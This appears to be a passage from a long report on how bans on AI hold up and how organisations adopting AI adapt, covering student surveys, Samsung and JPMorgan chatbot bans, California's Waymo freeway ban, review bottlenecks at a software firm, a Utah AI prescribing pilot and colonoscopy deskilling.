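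The study did suggest that a ban could hurt some students' job prospects after graduation. In a separate experiment, 1,143 Norwegian managers rated imaginary job candidates, and women with top grades scored 7.6% higher if they had generative AI skills. Men got no similar benefit.

These are stated intentions about an imaginary course, and real students might be more cautious if a professor could punish them. The survey also dates from when chatbots were newer and weaker. Still, it is a reason not to judge a ban only by its average effect. Academics who refuse AI on principle would accept the disadvantage, but a student who merely follows the rules hasn't chosen that disadvantage on principle.

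### Employers replace their bans

Some large companies banned chatbots in 2023 because they feared staff would leak confidential information. JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February. Samsung banned generative AI on company devices and networks in May, after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.

Both companies later gave staff AI tools that the companies controlled. Samsung introduced its own model, Gauss, that November. By the summer of 2024, JPMorgan was giving tens of thousands of employees LLM Suite, which let them use OpenAI's models through the bank's own system. The companies had objected to where their data went, so they could allow AI once they had a safer place to send it. A more secure tool wouldn't address the objection of a school that thinks children should write their own essays.

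Staff without an approved AI tool may use their own. In earlier interviews, people who work in critical infrastructure reported this where approval took years. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries that the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and more than half had presented AI's work as their own.

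People may not admit to breaking rules, so the true figures could be higher. But the survey covers breaches of any AI policy, including rules about what information staff may upload. It doesn't show how many employees would defy a complete ban, or how many would stop using outside tools if their employer offered a good one.

### California takes Waymo off the freeway

A driverless car is much harder to hide than a chatbot. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began running driverless taxis on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it voluntarily paused freeway rides because its cars had been driving into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and returned to the freeways in July.

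The fixes weren't good enough. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video spread widely online. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued freeway tests with people behind the wheel.

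The order has no end date. Waymo has to show the DMV that it has corrected the problems, including how its cars respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In May the company decided for itself when it was ready to return, and its cars made the same kind of mistake again within months. This time the DMV will review the evidence first. This doesn't guarantee a better decision, but the DMV has less to gain than Waymo from an early return.

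Passengers can't get round this ban with a VPN, and everyone on the road could see a car that broke it. Waymo can also stay in business, because its taxis can still use city streets. The main loss is probably airport trips. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, calling these "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock".

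The ban could still do some harm. Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. If that advantage also holds on freeways, passengers who switch to a human driver may be less safe. But the figure isn't specific to freeways, and a good average safety record doesn't rule out danger to road crews in a driverless car's path.

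### What makes a ban hold

Whether a ban works seems to depend most on whether the authority can see violations. California can see whether Waymo obeys, but a professor often can't tell who used ChatGPT. New York is in between, because it controls school devices but not the phones and computers that students own. An authority that can't see violations depends on people's willingness to comply, and Carvajal and colleagues' study of students suggests that this willingness varies a great deal.

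Having few suppliers also helps, because a regulator can then deal with companies instead of millions of users. The Garante needed changes from only one company. But a dominant supplier has more bargaining power. New York could make small vendors switch off their AI because they needed its contracts, whereas Google knows how much the schools depend on it. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Waymo as the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis, but California doesn't depend on Waymo in the same way, because people have other ways to travel.

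Clear conditions for lifting a ban give the company a reason to fix the problem rather than fight the ban. OpenAI changed its privacy controls within weeks of receiving the Garante's list of conditions. New York has set a date for recommendations, but its announcement doesn't specify what result would end the moratorium, so companies have less idea what they would need to prove.

People are more likely to accept a ban if they have a reasonable substitute, such as JPMorgan's internal tool. The substitute must also avoid the problem that prompted the ban. An Italian who switched from ChatGPT to another chatbot might have had the same privacy problem with a different company.

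By these standards, a limit on training frontier models should be easier to enforce than a ban on chatbots, because it involves only a few companies and their large data centres. Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to enforce, like a rule about homework, because outsiders can't check it. Models with public weights are even harder to ban, because no company could switch them off if a regulator like the Garante asked.

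## What happened in organisations that adopted AI

Many more organisations have adopted AI than have banned it. In his case against waiting, Mussington argued that staff learn to supervise AI by using it. If he is right, adoption should lead organisations to adapt. So far, though, most adopters seem to have added AI to their existing work and changed little else. Where work did change, people sometimes checked less of it than before.

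### Wide use, shallow use

Goldman Sachs estimates from Census Bureau data that about 25% of US business establishments now use AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Earlier figures aren't comparable because the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025, and it now asks about any business function.

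Employees report more AI use than businesses do. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, based on Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026. The Gallup and Census surveys are compatible because the Census question covers only the past two weeks and its results give small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same Census survey, found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI last winter.

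Most of this use is narrow. In the same paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborate. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of those who used AI, 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it. The Census Bureau found that fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees use AI at all, so these owners are probably keener on it than most. Other small firms are therefore unlikely to be better prepared.

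Profits haven't risen with use either. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, carried out for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Over that year, the share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44%.

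The 37% is a crude measure because it is the share of companies that report any effect, so it would stay flat if the same companies went from a tiny gain to a large one. Profits could also stay flat while productivity rose, if competitors all used AI and passed the savings on to customers. But the share with large gains, at least 5% of operating profit, has also stayed at about 6%. Tinkoff and colleagues say these companies redesign their workflows around AI instead of inserting it into old ones. McKinsey sells help with redesigning workflows, and well-run companies may be better at both redesign and profit, so the survey doesn't prove that redesign causes the gains. Studies that follow work from one stage to the next provide better evidence.

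### Why gains stall

Suppose a team's programmers write 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. If AI doubles the writing to 20, the team finishes 12 changes a week, only 20% more than before, and the other eight join the review queue every week. Any further increase in writing speed would lengthen the queue without raising output.

Real stages are a little more flexible, because a reviewer can skim. Economists describe this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 0 if extra work at one stage can't make up for a shortage at another, and higher the more easily it can. Let *X* be the work that AI speeds up and *H* the human work that follows, both equal to 1 at the start. If they matter equally and the elasticity is 0.25, output is

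(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *X* raises output by 21%. Raising it tenfold gives 26%, the most that any increase in *X* alone can give. Raising *X* tenfold and *H* by half together increases output by 89%. By this reasoning, an organisation that has already sped up one stage gains more by expanding the slow stage than by buying a better model.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated the figure of 0.25 in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using the work of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. Choosing matches from a year earlier avoids comparing adopters with people who were also using AI without the researchers' knowledge.

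Programmers who used the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more *commits* (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product, as the bottleneck explanation predicts. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown moderately since 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any of the four marketplaces.

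Programmers choose when to adopt a tool, and may do so just as they start a busy project. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and they found no sign of different trends before adoption. The app figures are harder to interpret, because the extra apps may be poor or people may need longer than three months to find the good ones.

### A company that doubled its output

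In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

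The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, and compared this with the change among developers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. Their main estimate of the total gain is 46%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time.

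The developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work, since the typical pull request got larger. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company's total number of pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

The company adapted by bringing in AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the number of pull requests had also tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

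This is adaptation in the sense of changing how an organisation works, but it isn't clear that it reduces harm. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't unusually likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But security flaws and code that nobody understands can take years to cause trouble, and an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes that an AI author makes.

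The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so most firms should expect smaller gains. Its experience with reviewers may be more typical. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

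José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, spent most of a decade with his team working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how he gave the problem to the company's Co-Scientist agent in 2024, before the team had published its answer. Within two days the agent returned five ranked explanations, with the right one at the top. A team without Penadés's results would still have needed experiments to find out which was right.

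The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Google sells the kind of AI it asked about. A longer backlog can also be useful, because a laboratory with 50 untested ideas can pick better ones than a laboratory with five, if it can tell which are promising. But if AI only adds ideas and nobody expands the laboratories, discoveries will increase much less than hypotheses do.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

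The economic historian Paul David described an earlier delay of this kind in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He compared computers with electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. When they first bought electric motors, many used them to turn the old shafts, which saved some fuel but left the factory as it was.

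The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and people who knew how to design them, and owners rarely had good reason to demolish a factory that still made money. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and slightly more than half by the early 1920s. Manufacturing productivity accelerated only then, about 40 years after the first central power station opened.

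A modern version of the same pattern appeared at the software company, where AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

AI could spread through organisations faster than motors did, because software is easier to rebuild than a factory and AI can do some of the rebuilding. David's history doesn't guarantee that AI will bring large gains, and a company could wait decades for a benefit that never arrives. The delay between installing AI and reorganising around it also matters for safety, because an organisation may already face the new risks while still relying on checks that predate AI.

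### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah tried to design the checks in advance. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Physicians supervise it less closely as it builds up a record. If each patient gets one prescription and the physicians find no serious errors, the record supports these conclusions with 95% confidence:

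| Patients | What physicians do | What a spotless record would show |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription | Fewer than about 3% are seriously wrong |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards | Fewer than about 0.6% are seriously wrong |
| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Introducing the AI in stages lets Utah adapt as it goes, so it doesn't have to decide at the outset how far to trust the AI. The stages also reduce the physicians' workload as the number of patients grows, which should prevent a queue like the software company's.

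Five hundred patients are enough to find common errors but too few to find rare ones. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no case among the first 500. The weekly samples could be slow to catch a decline. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, physicians check 20 of them, and 1% of prescriptions are wrong. The physicians would find their first mistake after five or six weeks on average, by which time the AI would have made about 11.

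Physicians might approve almost anything, as the software company's reviewers increasingly did, so a low rate of rejected prescriptions wouldn't be enough to show that the pilot works. The evidence would be more convincing if physicians wrote down their own decisions before seeing the AI's, at least for some patients, and if Nolla published how often the two differed. Follow-up should show that patients' skin improved about as much as it does after an ordinary visit, with no more side effects. It should also include people the AI turned away and people who turned out to have a condition other than acne.

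Utah would also need to show that it can tighten supervision again. It could publish an error rate above which the pilot would return to full approval, or adopt a rule that restarts the patient count whenever Nolla changes the model. Without that rule, data from the first 500 patients would, after a change, describe software no longer in use.

The drugs in this pilot are a reason for optimism about it, but they also limit what other regulators can learn from it. A wrong acne cream usually harms a patient less than a wrong heart drug, so Utah can learn from mistakes with less risk to patients. A regulator considering an AI that prescribes heart drugs would need many more supervised patients.

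### Can slow governments oversee AI?

Governments have adopted AI too, though the available counts are old for a technology that changes so quickly. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies had grown from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The counts include projects still in development, so they don't measure how much agencies rely on AI. In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. Seventy percent said a lack of skills was a barrier.

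Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, argue that governments that fall behind will be exposed to AI's harms and miss its benefits. They say the technical information officials receive may be months or even years out of date.

The claim that slow adopters can't oversee AI because they don't understand it is partly right. An official who has watched a chatbot invent a court case will probably ask a vendor better questions. But everyday use in hospitals didn't show how many cases the Epic Sepsis Model missed. Researchers had to test it properly to find out. People who use a system learn how to get work out of it, but they may never learn how often it fails unless somebody measures.

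Governments can also learn about AI without depending on it. AISI understands the hacking abilities of frontier models because it hired people to test them, which didn't require Britain to use those models to manage its tax records. Drug regulators work in much the same way. Two of the examples Nagar and Eaves recommend, AISI itself and information-sharing agreements between testing institutes, follow this approach. Another of their examples is a French public-sector laboratory where officials experiment with AI directly.

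A government that adopts AI quickly may become worse at overseeing it, because it comes to depend on the companies it regulates and its officials have a reason to play down the failures of a system they bought. Slow adoption is therefore less of a problem for oversight than a shortage of technical staff, which fast adopters can also have.

### Losing the skill to do without it

The strongest evidence against learning by adoption comes from a study of bowel examinations at four centres in Poland, which began using AI to find polyps in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

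Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. That is six fewer patients per hundred, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention.

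The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients before and after were different people. When the same centres used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the doctors had found without AI in the earlier period. This is hard to explain by lost skill alone. Since AI usually raises detection in trials, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive even when using AI. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

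If the finding holds up, it weakens the safeguard that many adopters depend on, which is a person checking the AI's work. The AI's presence may make that person worse at catching its mistakes. Programmers could face a similar problem if they approve code without reading it closely, though He and colleagues didn't measure programmers' skills.

### Whether adopters can still withdraw

Loss of skill would also make it harder to stop using AI. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work off Claude, and the software company that He and colleagues studied dropped the coding tool Cursor once most of its developers had taken up another. Both organisations switched to AI from other suppliers, so neither had to go back to doing the work without AI.

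That would be much harder for the software company. AI now writes about 90% of its pull requests, and a good part of that code has never been read closely. Other companies are becoming dependent in a less visible way. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. An organisation that later gave up those tools would have to maintain that software by hand or buy the product.

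Dependence on AI affects the race objection as well as the case for adaptation. Every organisation that can't work without AI has a reason to oppose a pause that would make it more expensive or unavailable. But an ordinary pause in training would leave existing models running, so it would affect these organisations much less than a ban on use would.

An off switch for AI is useful only if people can still do the work without AI. Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer than hospitals. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it had found an increase in manual flying errors and thought that constant use of autopilot could erode pilots' skills. A hospital could do the same by scheduling some colonoscopies without AI and tracking what each doctor finds. Some patients might lose the benefit of the AI's help, so the hospital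 would have to weigh that loss when deciding how much practice to schedule.
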